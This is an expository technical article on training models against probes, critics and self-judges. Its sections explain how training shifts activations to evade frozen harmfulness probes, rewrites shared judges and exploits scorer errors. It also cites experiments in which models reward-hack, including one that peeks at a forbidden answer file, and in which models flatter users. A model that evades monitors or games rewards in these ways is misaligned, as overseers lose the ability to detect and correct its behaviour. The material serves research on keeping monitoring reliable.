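# Keeping Probes and Critics Separate from the Models They Help Train

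## Probes, critics and joint training

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and these intermediate lists are the network's activations. Each layer's computation depends on its weights, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has billions of them. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs were on a batch of examples. Each step is based on the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes with each weight. Backpropagation computes the gradient by applying the chain rule backward through the layers, starting from the loss.

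In the simplest case, the loss compares the network's output with a known right answer. For many properties developers want, such as honesty in a chatbot, nobody has enough right answers, so developers add a second component to score the network. This scorer may read the activations or only the finished outputs, and it may stay fixed during training or learn along with the network. If training can change the scorer or the activations it reads, the score may improve without the property improving. Researchers have therefore tried several ways of keeping the scorer and the model separate, with mixed results.

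### Kinds of scorer

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and predicts a property, for example whether a statement is false. Let h be the activations at one layer while a language model processes the statement. A linear probe computes

s = w · h + b

which means that it multiplies each activation by a weight of its own, adds up the results and adds a constant b. The sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), then squeezes s into the range from 0 to 1, where it serves as the probability that the statement is false. With only two activations, h = (2, −1), and with w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the score is 1.5 and the probability about 0.82. To fit the probe, a researcher collects statements of known truth, records h for each, and adjusts w and b until the predictions match. The points where s = 0 form a flat boundary through the space of activations, with "false" on one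 side and "true" on the other.

An auxiliary classifier is also attached to a middle layer, but its errors are used to train the network as well as the classifier. For example, a network that names the object in a photograph may have an auxiliary classifier halfway through that predicts the name from the activations computed so far.

A critic is a learned component that scores a model's states or outputs, and those scores are used to train the model. For a simulated robot arm, the critic might estimate how much reward will follow if the arm applies certain torques in its current position.

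A scorer can also consist largely of the model it scores. *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (2026) describes a verifier for a model that fills in text block by block. The verifier runs the generator's network with its weights frozen and adds a scoring head and an adapter, which together amount to about 1% of the network's parameters. This verifier chooses between drafts and does not train the generator.

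### The joint objective

Write θ for the model's weights and φ for the scorer's. On an input x the model produces activations h_θ(x), and the scorer turns them into a score g_φ(h_θ(x)). Training both at once means lowering

L(θ, φ) = L_task(θ) + λ · L_probe(g_φ(h_θ(x)))

where L_task is the loss on the model's main job, L_probe converts the score into a penalty, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The gradient for the scorer's weights is λ · ∂L_probe/∂φ. The gradient for the model's weights has two parts:

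∂L_task/∂θ + λ · (∂L_probe/∂h) · (∂h/∂θ)

The second part passes through the scorer. It pushes the weights towards activations that score better, whatever happens to the outputs.

The symbol L_probe is used for two different objectives. Fitting a probe means making it accurate on labelled examples, while training a model against a probe means lowering the probe's reading of something unwanted. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) separates the two. It fits probes on completions with labels such as harmful or benign. The model then generates its own completions and receives a penalty of max(0, 1 + z) per token and per probe, where z is the probe's score and a positive z indicates the unwanted property. The penalty is zero when z is −1 or lower. The probes stay fixed while the model updates. Between updates, the experimenters either leave the probes unchanged,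 continue fitting them from their current weights, or replace them with newly fitted ones.

Developers can break up the joint objective in several ways. They can freeze the probe's weights. They can place a stop-gradient before the probe, which treats the activations as constants so that no training signal flows back through them. Or they can save a frozen copy of the model and have it re-read the trained model's outputs, so that the probe scores the copy's activations instead of live activations, which come from the model under training.

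| Arrangement | Scorer's weights φ | Model's weights θ | Activations the scorer reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe weights | Fixed | Move, on task loss and probe loss | Live; change with every update |
| Stop-gradient before the probe | Move, to fit the probe | Move, on task loss only | Live; change with every update |
| Probe on a frozen copy | Fixed | Move, on task loss and on the score as a reward | The copy's; change only if the outputs change |
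| Everything trained together | Move | Move, on task loss and probe loss | Live; change with every update |

The table is based on the assumptions that θ and φ share no weights and that, behind a stop-gradient, developers use the score only for measurement. Once they use that score as a reward, it influences the model again through a different kind of gradient.

### Gradients with and without the scorer's slope

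Reinforcement learning is training by reward, and its name for the model that chooses actions or words is the policy. Suppose that a policy with weights θ produces an output x with probability p_θ(x), and that a scorer gives it the score f(x). The aim is to raise the average score. Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, derive the standard estimator from one identity, ∇p = p · ∇log p:

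∇_θ E[f(x)] = ∫ f(x) ∇_θ p_θ(x) dx = E[f(x) · ∇_θ log p_θ(x)]

In practice the developer samples some outputs, scores them, and makes each one more likely in proportion to its score. This method, known as the policy gradient, score-function or REINFORCE estimator, works even if f is a black box. Subtracting a constant baseline from the scores leaves the average gradient unchanged and usually reduces its noise.

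A pathwise gradient differentiates the score f itself. The output must be a smooth function x(z, θ) of the weights θ and some random noise z, and the gradient is then E[∇_x f · ∂x/∂θ]. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) contrasts the two methods by the information they use, since the policy gradient uses only the value of the score and the pathwise gradient also uses its slope. This makes a large difference for gaming a scorer, because the slope points directly towards whatever raises the score, including the scorer's errors, whereas a policy gradient can reinforce an error only after a sampled output has triggered it.

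With live activations, the score depends on θ through both the choice of output and the activations that accompany it. The full gradient is E[f_θ(x) · ∇_θ log p_θ(x)] + E[∇_θ f_θ(x)]. An ordinary policy gradient drops the second term, so it does not directly push the model towards activations that score higher for the same text, though the activations may still drift as a side effect of other changes.

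Pathwise gradients have their own limit in language models. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) points out that the last step turns numbers into definite words and runs a checking program on them, which yields a score that is flat almost everywhere, so its slope carries no signal. The method therefore applies a critic to the intermediate states and refits it on the current policy's outputs after every update, since a critic with the wrong slope biases the training.

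"Policy gradient" without an adjective usually means the score-function kind, but the "deterministic policy gradient" of robot control is a pathwise gradient that passes through a critic. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) relabels it as pathwise.

Training is on-policy if it uses outputs from the current version of the model, and off-policy if it uses outputs from earlier versions or another source. The distinction also matters for fitting a probe, because a probe fitted to an earlier version's outputs may be less accurate on the current version's. This loss of accuracy is called staleness.

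Developers often restrain the policy with a KL penalty, training it to maximise the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the policy π to a reference policy π_ref. This divergence is the average, over outputs x of π, of log π(x) − log π_ref(x). *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) says the penalty is meant to keep the policy close to the initial one and so prevent reward hacking, the collection of reward without the intended behaviour. It also notes that some recent training recipes omit the penalty. Two models can give every output the same probability, which makes the divergence zero, and still have different activations, so a KL penalty alone does not stop the activations a probe reads from changing.

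### Where the arrangements come from

Joint training began in image recognition as an aid to training deep networks. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*, built a network with 22 layers of weights and worried that gradients would not carry well through all of them. They attached auxiliary classifiers to middle layers, added the extra losses with a weight of 0.3, and removed the classifiers after training. The benefit was smaller than they had hoped. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) reports that networks with and without an auxiliary classifier trained almost identically until late in training, when the classifier gave a slightly higher final accuracy. The paper argues that auxiliary classifiers act as regularisers, which limit overfitting. Gaming was hardly a concern because the auxiliary classifiers learned from the same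 true labels as the network, and nobody relied on their scores afterwards.

Generative adversarial networks set the two parts against each other. In the design of Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, a generator G turns random noise into samples, and a discriminator D estimates the probability that a sample came from real data. D tries to raise, and G to lower, the quantity

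E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where x is real data and z is noise. Training alternates between k updates of D and one of G, with k = 1 in the experiments. For a fixed generator the best discriminator outputs p_data/(p_data + p_g), the share of real data among all samples at that point, and this equals one half everywhere once the generator matches the data. The convergence proof assumes that D reaches its best form before each step of G. Goodfellow and his co-authors warned against training G too much without updating D, because G may then collapse many different noise inputs into the same output. A generator that outruns its scorer was thus a known hazard from the start.

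Reinforcement learning contributed the slow copy. A deep Q-network estimates the future reward of each action, and its training target includes the network's own estimate for the next situation, so every update also shifts the target. The usual remedy, which Lee, Park and Lee (2025), in *Deep Q-Learning with Gradient Target Tracking*, summarise before proposing an alternative, is to compute targets from a copy that stays fixed for a number of iterations and then gives way to a newer one. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, let the copy follow gradually instead:

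θ′ ← τθ + (1 − τ)θ′, with τ much smaller than 1

*Continuous Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) trained an actor, which picks the action, by a pathwise gradient through a critic, off-policy on past experience from a replay buffer. Learning was very poor in many of its environments without target networks, which are slowly updated copies of the actor and critic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Parameterized Action Space* (2015) explains that the critic influences the updates of both networks, so its errors can feed back until one or both diverge. Target networks steady the critic's training targets, but they do not shield the critic from the actor, which still receives its gradient through the live critic.

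Probes came from a different tradition, measurement. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They kept the probes from influencing the model by using a stop-gradient or by managing the probes' parameters separately from the model's. On ResNet-50, a standard image network, the probes' error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block they measured. In a deliberately over-deep network with a shortcut past its first half, they used probes to find that the bypassed half did nothing useful. They also raised the idea of training a model so that linear classifiers could not use some of its layers, and noted that the probes would then no longer be non-invasive.

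### Measuring a probe

A probe outputs a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which that score counts as an alarm. The true positive rate is the share of real cases that the probe flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. If a probe for false statements flags 160 of 200 false statements and 40 of 800 true ones, its true positive rate is 80% and its false positive rate is 5%.

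Lowering a probe's threshold raises both its true positive rate and its false positive rate. Plotting one against the other for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it is the AUC (or AUROC). AUC equals the probability that a random real case scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), whose reward probes read a frozen copy of the model, used AUC as its main measure for selecting probes. AUC doesn't measure how well a probe works at a particular threshold, which matters during training. If a model's activations shift so that every score drops by the same amount, the AUC stays the same, but the true positive rate at the old threshold may fall to zero.

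### Four routes to a good score

Training follows the gradient toward a better score, whether or not the model acquires the property the score is meant to measure. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, by Goodfire, a company that works on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside models), states the common worry about probes: "the model will simply learn to fool the probe". Goodfire considers this worry justified only for naive implementations. A model can reach a good score without the property by shifting its activations, changing the scorer, developing a hidden code shared with the scorer, or finding outputs that the scorer misjudges.

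A model in training can lower its score by shifting its activations only if the scorer reads those activations. For a linear probe with weight vector w, adding −c · w/‖w‖² to the activation vector h lowers the score by exactly c, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Later layers can learn to compensate for the shift, so that the model behaves as before. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports this kind of evasion with frozen probes, where the activations crossed the boundary but the unwanted behaviour remained. These shifts can't affect a probe that reads a frozen copy of the model, because training doesn't change the copy's weights.

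In rewriting, training changes the scorer itself because the scorer shares weights with the model. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (Chen and Pan, 2026) studied image generators that judge their own pictures with weights they also use to generate them. A stop-gradient on the reward blocks the pathwise signal, but the policy update still alters the shared weights and therefore changes the judge. Protecting the judge requires scoring with a fixed set of weights.

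A hidden code can arise when a model and its scorer both learn from a loss that rewards them for agreeing. For example, a generator might write explanations that a reader uses to judge whether an answer is correct. The joint loss falls if the explanations become clearer, but it can fall just as well if the generator puts a comma in a particular place whenever the answer is correct and the reader learns to rely on the comma. A discriminator and its generator have opposing losses, so training does not reward them for sharing such a code, and a frozen scorer cannot learn a new one.

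A model can still search for outputs that the scorer misjudges, which Chen and Pan call exploiting, even when the scorer is fixed and reads only a frozen copy of the model. Every scorer makes mistakes, and a model rewarded for high scores will drift towards outputs where those mistakes are in its favour. This gets easier as the scorer becomes stale, because it makes more errors on outputs that are further from the examples it was fitted on. Freezing does not prevent exploiting, because the model must still be able to change its outputs to learn.

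## What happens when gradients pass through a frozen probe

Freezing a probe fixes w and b in the score s = w · h + b, but not the activations h. A training signal that passes back through the frozen probe can therefore still change h.

### The direction of the push

Suppose that a positive score indicates an unwanted property. A common penalty is log(1 + e^s), the loss the probe would have if every example carried the label "property absent". Its slope with respect to s is σ(s), and the slope of s with respect to h is w. By the chain rule, a gradient step of size η with penalty weight λ changes the activations by

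Δh = −ηλσ(s)w

This step always points along −w. Its length scales with σ(s), which falls from 0.98 at s = 4 to 0.02 at s = −4, so the step becomes very small once the probe no longer detects the property. Changes in h at right angles to w don't change s, so the penalty neither causes nor prevents them.

In practice, training moves h only by changing the model's weights θ. Let J be the matrix of derivatives ∂h/∂θ. The weights move by −ηλσ(s)Jᵀw, and the activations move by roughly −ηλσ(s)JJᵀw. The matrix JJᵀ can turn the step away from w, so the activations may also shift in other directions. The score still falls, because w · JJᵀw equals ‖Jᵀw‖², which is positive unless Jᵀw is zero. Layers after the probe get no gradient from the penalty, so they change only through the task loss, which trains them to keep producing the outputs the task rewards.

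### A two-dimensional example

In a simple example, a layer has only two activations, h₁ and h₂. Examples with the unwanted property have mean (2, 3), and examples without it have mean (−2, −3). Either coordinate would separate the two classes, but the probe uses only h₁, with w = (1, 0), b = 0 and a threshold of 0. A later layer produces the unwanted behaviour whenever h₂ is positive.

The developer now applies the penalty to examples with the property. With ηλ = 0.5, the first step lowers the mean of h₁ from 2 to 1.56. The sixth step takes it below zero, and after eleven steps the class mean is at about (−1, 3). The old probe no longer flags the average example. Since h₂ has not changed, the behaviour continues, and a new probe with w = (0, 1) would separate the classes as well as before.

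If each class's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the old probe's true positive rate falls from 98% to 16%. Its AUC falls less steeply, from 0.998 to 0.76, because examples with the property still score higher on average (−1) than examples without it (−2). Lowering the threshold to −1.5 would raise the true positive rate to 69%, but it would also raise the false positive rate from 2% to 31%.

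The result depends on what the later layer computes. If the behaviour depended on h₁ alone, the same shift would have ended it. If it depended on whether h₁ + h₂ was positive, the shift would only have reduced the sum from 5 to 2. The behaviour would have continued until h₁ fell below −3, and by then σ(s) is under 0.05, so the gradient pushing h₁ down is small.

A developer could penalise the whole difference between the classes, which would cover h₂ as well. However, *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), which tries to make a model's activations on memorised text resemble those on other text, explains that constraining the whole difference reduces capability, because most of it supports the model's other behaviour. Its method therefore penalises only the component that a probe reads.

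### Measurements in language models

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) passed gradients through harmfulness probes in two language models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct without its refusal mechanism. Training ran for 50 updates on harmful prompts, with the hinge penalty max(0, 1 + z) applied to live activations at layer 19. Both models started at about 0.70 on an automated harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, and with a frozen probe their scores stalled between 0.53 and 0.62.

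The original probe's AUC on held-out answers fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64, and refitting the training probe during the run did not prevent this. The models had changed how the original probe ranked the answers, since lowering every score by the same amount would have left the AUC unchanged. A newly fitted linear probe still reached 0.84 to 0.86, so harmfulness was still easy to read from the activations. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* likewise reports that harmfulness stays linearly encoded after a model has evaded a frozen probe.

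To isolate the effect of the gradient, Fel and his co-authors started from a training loss computed on a frozen copy of the model, then added the hinge penalty through the fixed probe on live activations. With the penalty added, the original probe's AUC dropped by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74. Each figure comes from a single run, but the AUC fell on both models. When the researchers used the probe's score as a reward, without a gradient through the activations, its AUC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86.

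Longer training made the damage worse. After 400 updates on Mistral, the original probe's AUC was 0.30, so harmful answers usually scored lower than safe ones. Probes fitted to the original model at other layers also lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards, as expected, since the gradient from layer 19 passes through all the layers below it. The activations also grew. Training excluded tokens whose activation vectors were more than twice the usual length, and some tokens eventually crossed that limit. The penalty then stopped acting on them, so a low measured loss could simply mean that activations had grown past the limit.

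### When the behaviour changes instead

A model can also lower its score by giving up the behaviour, and the penalty does not distinguish between the two. Training tends to favour whichever change lowers the total loss faster. In the two-dimensional example, moving the class mean past the probe took a shift of 3 units. Moving it all the way to the mean of the harmless class would take √(4² + 6²), or about 7.2 units, and would change the outputs too. But gradient descent follows the local slope and does not compare end points in advance, so it can produce the smaller shift even if a change of behaviour would eventually have given a lower loss.

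The task loss matters because it can reward what the probe penalises. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, fine-tuned the language model Gemma-3-1B on toxic internet comments and added a frozen probe's toxicity probability to the loss. The model gave toxic responses to 22% of test prompts before training, 38% after ordinary fine-tuning and 35% after fine-tuning with the probe. The three-point gap between the two fine-tuning methods could easily be noise, since it comes from one run and 100 test prompts. Stronger penalties did not reliably help, as toxicity stayed between 36% and 42% when they averaged ten probes and raised the penalty weight λ from 1 to 1000.

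The shape of their penalty may have contributed. The slope of the probe's probability with respect to its score s is σ(s)(1 − σ(s)), which is only 0.02 at s = 4, so the penalty pushed least on the examples the probe was surest about. The training probe's AUC ended at 0.942, versus 0.974 after ordinary fine-tuning, and newly fitted probes reached 0.973. Wehner and Fritz suggest that the scores fell but their order stayed mostly the same, as in the example above.

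Another experiment used a probe only to pick the least and most toxic of five candidate responses, then trained the model to prefer the less toxic one. No gradient passed through the probe. Toxicity fell from 23% to 14%, and the probe's AUC stayed at 0.977. The model also had no toxic comments to imitate in this run, so the missing gradient is not the only difference between the two experiments.

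A small model analysed by Fel and colleagues shows how the task loss can restore a feature that developers try to remove. It has two linear layers, and a fixed projection between them deletes the directions that carry an unwanted feature x. This is the limiting case of a very strong penalty. Let c be the column of first-layer weights that carries x into the hidden layer, r the part of the output weights that survives the projection, and δ the error in the output. Gradient descent then gives

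dc/dt = −r · E[δx]

Before the deletion, a well-trained model's errors are uncorrelated with x, so E[δx] is zero. The deletion removes x's contribution to the output. With squared error, standardised inputs and a feature independent of the others, E[δx] then becomes −β, where β is the weight that the best linear predictor gives to x. The vector c therefore immediately starts to grow along r, a direction the output layer already uses. If β is zero, x does not help with the task and nothing drives this growth.

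The pull is also weaker if other features can substitute for x. In a simplified version of the same model, where x has correlation ρ with the acceptable features, performance recovers quickly at first and then slowly. At the end of the quick phase, reliance on x is back to about half its original level, and the remaining extra loss is ½(1 − ρ) of what the deletion caused. With ρ = 0.9 that is 5%, so a developer who stops there recovers most of the lost performance with about half the original reliance on x. Stopping early gains almost nothing when ρ is near zero.

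The researchers saw similar rebuilding in an image classifier. They trained it on 2,066 pictures in which every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land, and penalised its dependence on a fixed "background" direction in its activations. Accuracy on birds over the wrong background improved, but the network began encoding the background along a different direction. Because the background predicted every training label, encoding it again helped reduce the task loss.

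Reinforcement learning gave a more favourable result. Fel and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, another language model, on number puzzles where it could open a forbidden file containing the answer. Ordinary training raised the peeking rate from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. A penalty based on a probe's score nearly eliminated peeking, even when gradients passed through the score, and by the end the model solved 96% to 98% of puzzles honestly. In the run with gradients, the original probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) still fell from 0.98 to 0.57.

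Honest behaviour was easier to learn in this experiment because the answer was always the lowest number in a range given in the prompt, so the model could earn full reward without peeking. It helped that the penalty also entered the reward, which made sampled outputs with high probe scores less likely. The honest behaviour carried over to chess puzzles that the model had not trained on, where peeking fell from 30% to at most 0.4%. Damage to a probe therefore does not prove that the behaviour it was meant to detect has survived.

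A probe is easier to evade when many directions encode the property it detects, because the property remains easy to read from the others after one has moved. Wehner and Fritz fitted ten toxicity probes to separate sets of 500 examples and found an average cosine similarity of 0.25 between their weight vectors. If the weight vectors have length 1 and training shifts the activations by a distance c directly against one of these probes, the score of a probe at the average angle drops by only c/4. Some of the variation between probes may come from the small samples and not from the model, but the result shows that a shift against one probe can have little effect on another.

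A KL penalty discourages changes in behaviour but does not directly penalise changes in activations. Suppose the reference model complies with a harmful request 90% of the time and refuses otherwise. If training reduces compliance to 10%, the KL divergence on that prompt is at least 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76. If the model instead evades the probe by changing its activations, its behaviour can stay the same and the divergence can be zero. A KL penalty on prompts that elicit unwanted behaviour from the reference model therefore favours evasion. A KL penalty on unrelated prompts protects the model's other abilities and leaves it freer to change on the prompts that matter.

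### Adversarial removal of information

Researchers met a related problem years earlier, when they trained networks to discard information. The usual tool was gradient reversal, which *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced and Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, developed further. They wanted classifiers that would work on a new kind of data, for example a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews and applied to book reviews. Their network has a feature extractor with weights θ_f, a label predictor, and a domain classifier with weights θ_d that guesses which kind of data an example came from. With L_y for the label loss, L_d for the domain loss and μ for the step size, the updates are

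θ_f ← θ_f − μ(∂L_y/∂θ_f − λ · ∂L_d/∂θ_f)

θ_d ← θ_d − μλ · ∂L_d/∂θ_d

The domain classifier learns to tell the domains apart, while the feature extractor, because of the minus sign inside the bracket, learns to make them harder to distinguish. A gradient reversal layer between the two makes this possible with ordinary backpropagation by passing activations forward unchanged and flipping the sign of the gradient on the way back. The domain classifier keeps learning throughout, so it is harder to evade than a frozen probe.

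In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested whether the information disappears. They trained a small recurrent network to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user, and used gradient reversal against an adversary that predicted the author's race, gender or age. They balanced the data so that random guessing would be right half the time. After training, they froze the network and trained a new classifier, the attacker, with the same architecture and training examples as the adversary.

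For sentiment and race, the adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, which looked like complete success. The attacker reached 56.0%, and 59.7% in a further test on tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training. Without an adversary, the attacker's accuracy was 64.5%, so gradient reversal had removed some of the information but far from all of it. The other combinations gave similar results:

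| Main task and attribute | Attacker, no adversary | Attacker, after adversarial training | Main-task accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

An adversary at chance level shows only that this adversary, with its current weights, can no longer predict the attribute. Strengthening the adversary had mixed results. Using five adversaries at once lowered the attacker's accuracy to 54.8% on sentiment and race, but with ten the network could no longer learn its main task. Wider adversaries helped for gender and age but did not beat the standard one for race. Periodically resetting the adversary's weights did not improve on these methods.

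Elazar and Goldberg also checked whether the network had removed the attributes only from the examples it trained on. Attackers could recover the attributes from those examples too, with accuracies from 58.1% to 64.3%. Elazar and Goldberg concluded that developers should not trust the adversary's score and should check the result with a separately trained attacker. Using fresh probes in this way later became a standard test for gaming.

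### Concept erasure and its limits

A later method, RLACE, kept the adversarial game but restricted it to a linear predictor and a linear edit of limited rank, according to *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026). *LEACE* (2023) replaces the game with a direct computation of the smallest edit that makes the covariance between the activations and the concept zero. This edit guarantees that no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, a property called linear guardedness.

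If the concept label Z is known for every example, the formula is

X′ = X − Σ_XZ Σ_ZZ⁺ (Z − E[Z])

where X is the activation vector, Σ_XZ its covariance with the label and Σ_ZZ⁺ the (pseudo)inverse of the label's variance. This subtracts whatever part of X a linear regression on Z can predict. In the two-dimensional example, with classes of equal size, it would move the means (−1, 3) and (−2, −3) to the same point, (−1.5, 0). The old probe loses its signal, and so does a new probe on h₂.

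However, the guarantee covers only linear classifiers. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that linear guardedness does not make the activations independent of the concept, so a nonlinear classifier may still recover it. Fel and colleagues observed this when they applied LEACE at the ninth layer of their bird classifier and let the whole network continue training. At that layer, a newly fitted linear probe for the background had an AUC of 0.59, but a nonlinear probe exceeded 0.98. The two classes had the same mean but differently oriented spreads, and within two layers the network had turned that difference back into a signal that linear probes could detect.

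Further training also weakens the guarantee. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* notes that LEACE assumes a fixed concept, whereas a network that is still learning can encode the concept again. Concept erasure thus removed the need to rely on one particular adversary, but it did not protect a training target from a model that keeps adapting to it.

### Linear-probe penalties against sycophancy

An early success with probe penalties avoided the problem by leaving the language model's weights alone. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, wanted to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Developers commonly train chatbots with a reward model, a network that learns to predict which answers people prefer, and such networks often reward flattery. The researchers fitted a linear probe to a reward model's activations, using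 about 400 sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers. At the layer they chose, it classified 94% of test examples correctly. They then subtracted its score S from the ordinary reward R:

R̂ = R − λS

They set λ so that the probe's term varied three quarters as much as the original reward across answers to the same prompt. They optimised R̂ with best-of-N sampling, having the language model OpenChat-3.5 write up to 32 answers and keeping the highest-scoring one.

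In the test, users asked for comments on a poem and either said they liked it, said they disliked it, or gave no opinion. GPT-4 judged which comments were more positive. The measure was how often liked poems got a more positive comment than they did without an opinion, minus how often disliked poems did. With the reward model UltraRM, selecting from more answers increased this gap under the original reward and reduced it under R̂. With Starling-RM, a smaller reward model, the original reward already reduced the gap, and the probe reduced it further.

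This design left little room to evade the probe, because training changed neither the language model nor the reward model, and no gradient passed through the probe. Best-of-N sampling could still select answers that the probe misjudged, but only from the 32 that an unchanged model had written. The result therefore shows that the probe's score was useful for choosing answers, but not that it would remain useful as a training target. The method also requires access to the reward model's activations. The judge, GPT-4, was noisy. In a check on 20 poems, it changed its verdict 17.5% of the time when the order of the comments was reversed, so the experimenters ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

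Fel and colleagues later reduced sycophancy while training a language model's weights. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 on pairs of better and worse answers, and penalised how much a "sycophancy" direction in its activations affected the preference between the two. Sycophancy stayed close to its starting level, and the model kept nearly all the benchmark gains from fine-tuning, whether the direction was fixed or periodically refitted. In a run with refitting, the original direction's AUC for detecting sycophancy fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a newly trained linear probe still separated the classes perfectly.

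The task loss probably helped here. A language model judge found sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the training answers, and the sycophancy direction was nearly orthogonal to the average difference between better and worse answers (cosine below 0.1). The model could therefore learn most of what the data rewarded without moving along the penalised direction.

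## How shared weights let a generator change its own judge

The probes in the previous section had their own weights. A model can also judge its own outputs, so that developers do not need a separate scorer, but then the same weights produce both the outputs and the scores. A stop-gradient on the score does not keep such a judge fixed, because training the generator still updates the shared weights.

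### What a stop-gradient leaves open

Let φ be the trainable weights that the generator and the judge share, and J the generator's training objective, in which the score appears only as a constant. One training step is

φ ← φ + η∇_φJ

and it changes the judge's score R for a fixed picture z and prompt x by roughly

ΔR(z, x) ≈ η ∇_φR(z, x) · ∇_φJ

The stop-gradient removes from ∇_φJ any term that would raise the reward by altering the judge. But ΔR is zero only if the two gradients are at right angles, which training does not ensure.

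Suppose the judge's score is φ₁a + φ₂b, where a and b are two features of a picture and both weights start at 1. A picture that matches its prompt has features (1, 2) and scores 3. A picture that doesn't match has features (2, 0.5) and scores 2.5. If training the generator moves these shared weights to (1.5, 0.8), the scores become 3.1 and 3.4. Both scores have risen, and the picture that doesn't match now scores higher, although the pictures are the same and no gradient passed through the judge.

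Chen and Pan call it self-verifier capture when a model's own score rises during training while independent measures of quality fall. Exploiting the judge and rewriting it can both contribute. Some change in a shared judge's scores is unavoidable, so Chen and Pan count rewriting as harmful only if the judge gets worse at ranking good pictures above bad ones.

### Two judges, each shared or frozen

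Chen and Pan ran their main experiment on Scale-RAE, an image generator with about 3.9 billion parameters. Its language model reads the prompt and guides a second network, a diffusion transformer, which turns random noise into a latent. A latent is a compact list of numbers that a decoder can render as a picture. The language model can also read a latent and judge whether it matches a prompt, so it can score a picture without rendering it.

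The experimenters trained only adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a fixed base network. With θ_base for the base weights and φ for the adapter, the judge used one of two sets of weights:

ψ_shared = θ_base + φ

ψ_frozen = θ_base

The generator trained the same adapters in both cases, so the comparison changes only the weights that the judge uses.

They combined each option with two kinds of judge. The semantic judge's score is the language model's logit for "Yes" (the raw score behind the probability of that word) when it checks a latent against the prompt. The denoising judge adds noise to a finished latent and measures how well the diffusion transformer can undo it:

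R_den(z, x) = −E[‖v(z_t, t, x) − u‖²]

where z_t is the latent at noise level t, v is the network's prediction and u is the correct answer. Kim and Cho (2026), in *Improving Text to Image Generation with Intrinsic Self Confidence Rewards*, had proposed this kind of confidence as a training reward.

For each prompt the generator made 12 pictures, and their scores r_i became advantages:

Â_i = stopgrad((r_i − r̄) / (s_r + ε))

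Here r̄ and s_r are the mean and standard deviation of the 12 scores, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes pictures with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The exact probability of a picture is expensive to compute for this type of generator, so Chen and Pan used a substitute. They measured the error E_i with which the current network reproduces the steps that led to picture i, and set

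π(i) = exp(−E_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(−E_j/τ)

where τ controls how strongly the errors count. Each of the four combinations ran for 2,000 steps with five random seeds and no KL penalty.

Three separate networks that predict human preferences (HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward) tracked quality during training. Two benchmarks, GenEval and DPG-Bench, tested whether the final pictures showed what the prompts described. None of these scores influenced training in this experiment.

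### Exploiting a frozen judge

The original model scored 49.5 out of 100 on GenEval. The table shows the changes Chen and Pan measured after training and the diversity of the pictures made for a single prompt.

| Judge | Judge's weights | Change in GenEval (points) | Diversity (original model = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Frozen | −7.6 | 0.91 |
| Semantic | Shared | −9.4 | 0.85 |
| Denoising | Frozen | −0.3 | 0.60 |
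| Denoising | Shared | −0.2 | 0.56 |

The frozen semantic judge could not change, so exploitation of the judge alone explains the 7.6-point loss. With that judge, the model's own score rose and the panel's score fell in all five seeds. DPG-Bench scores also fell, by 3.0 points with the frozen semantic judge and 3.9 with the shared one.

The pictures still looked normal, and their scores on a likelihood measure stayed within the range that covers 95% of the original model's pictures. However, they followed the prompt less closely. In one example a cat turned from the window towards the viewer, and in another a white truck became a van.

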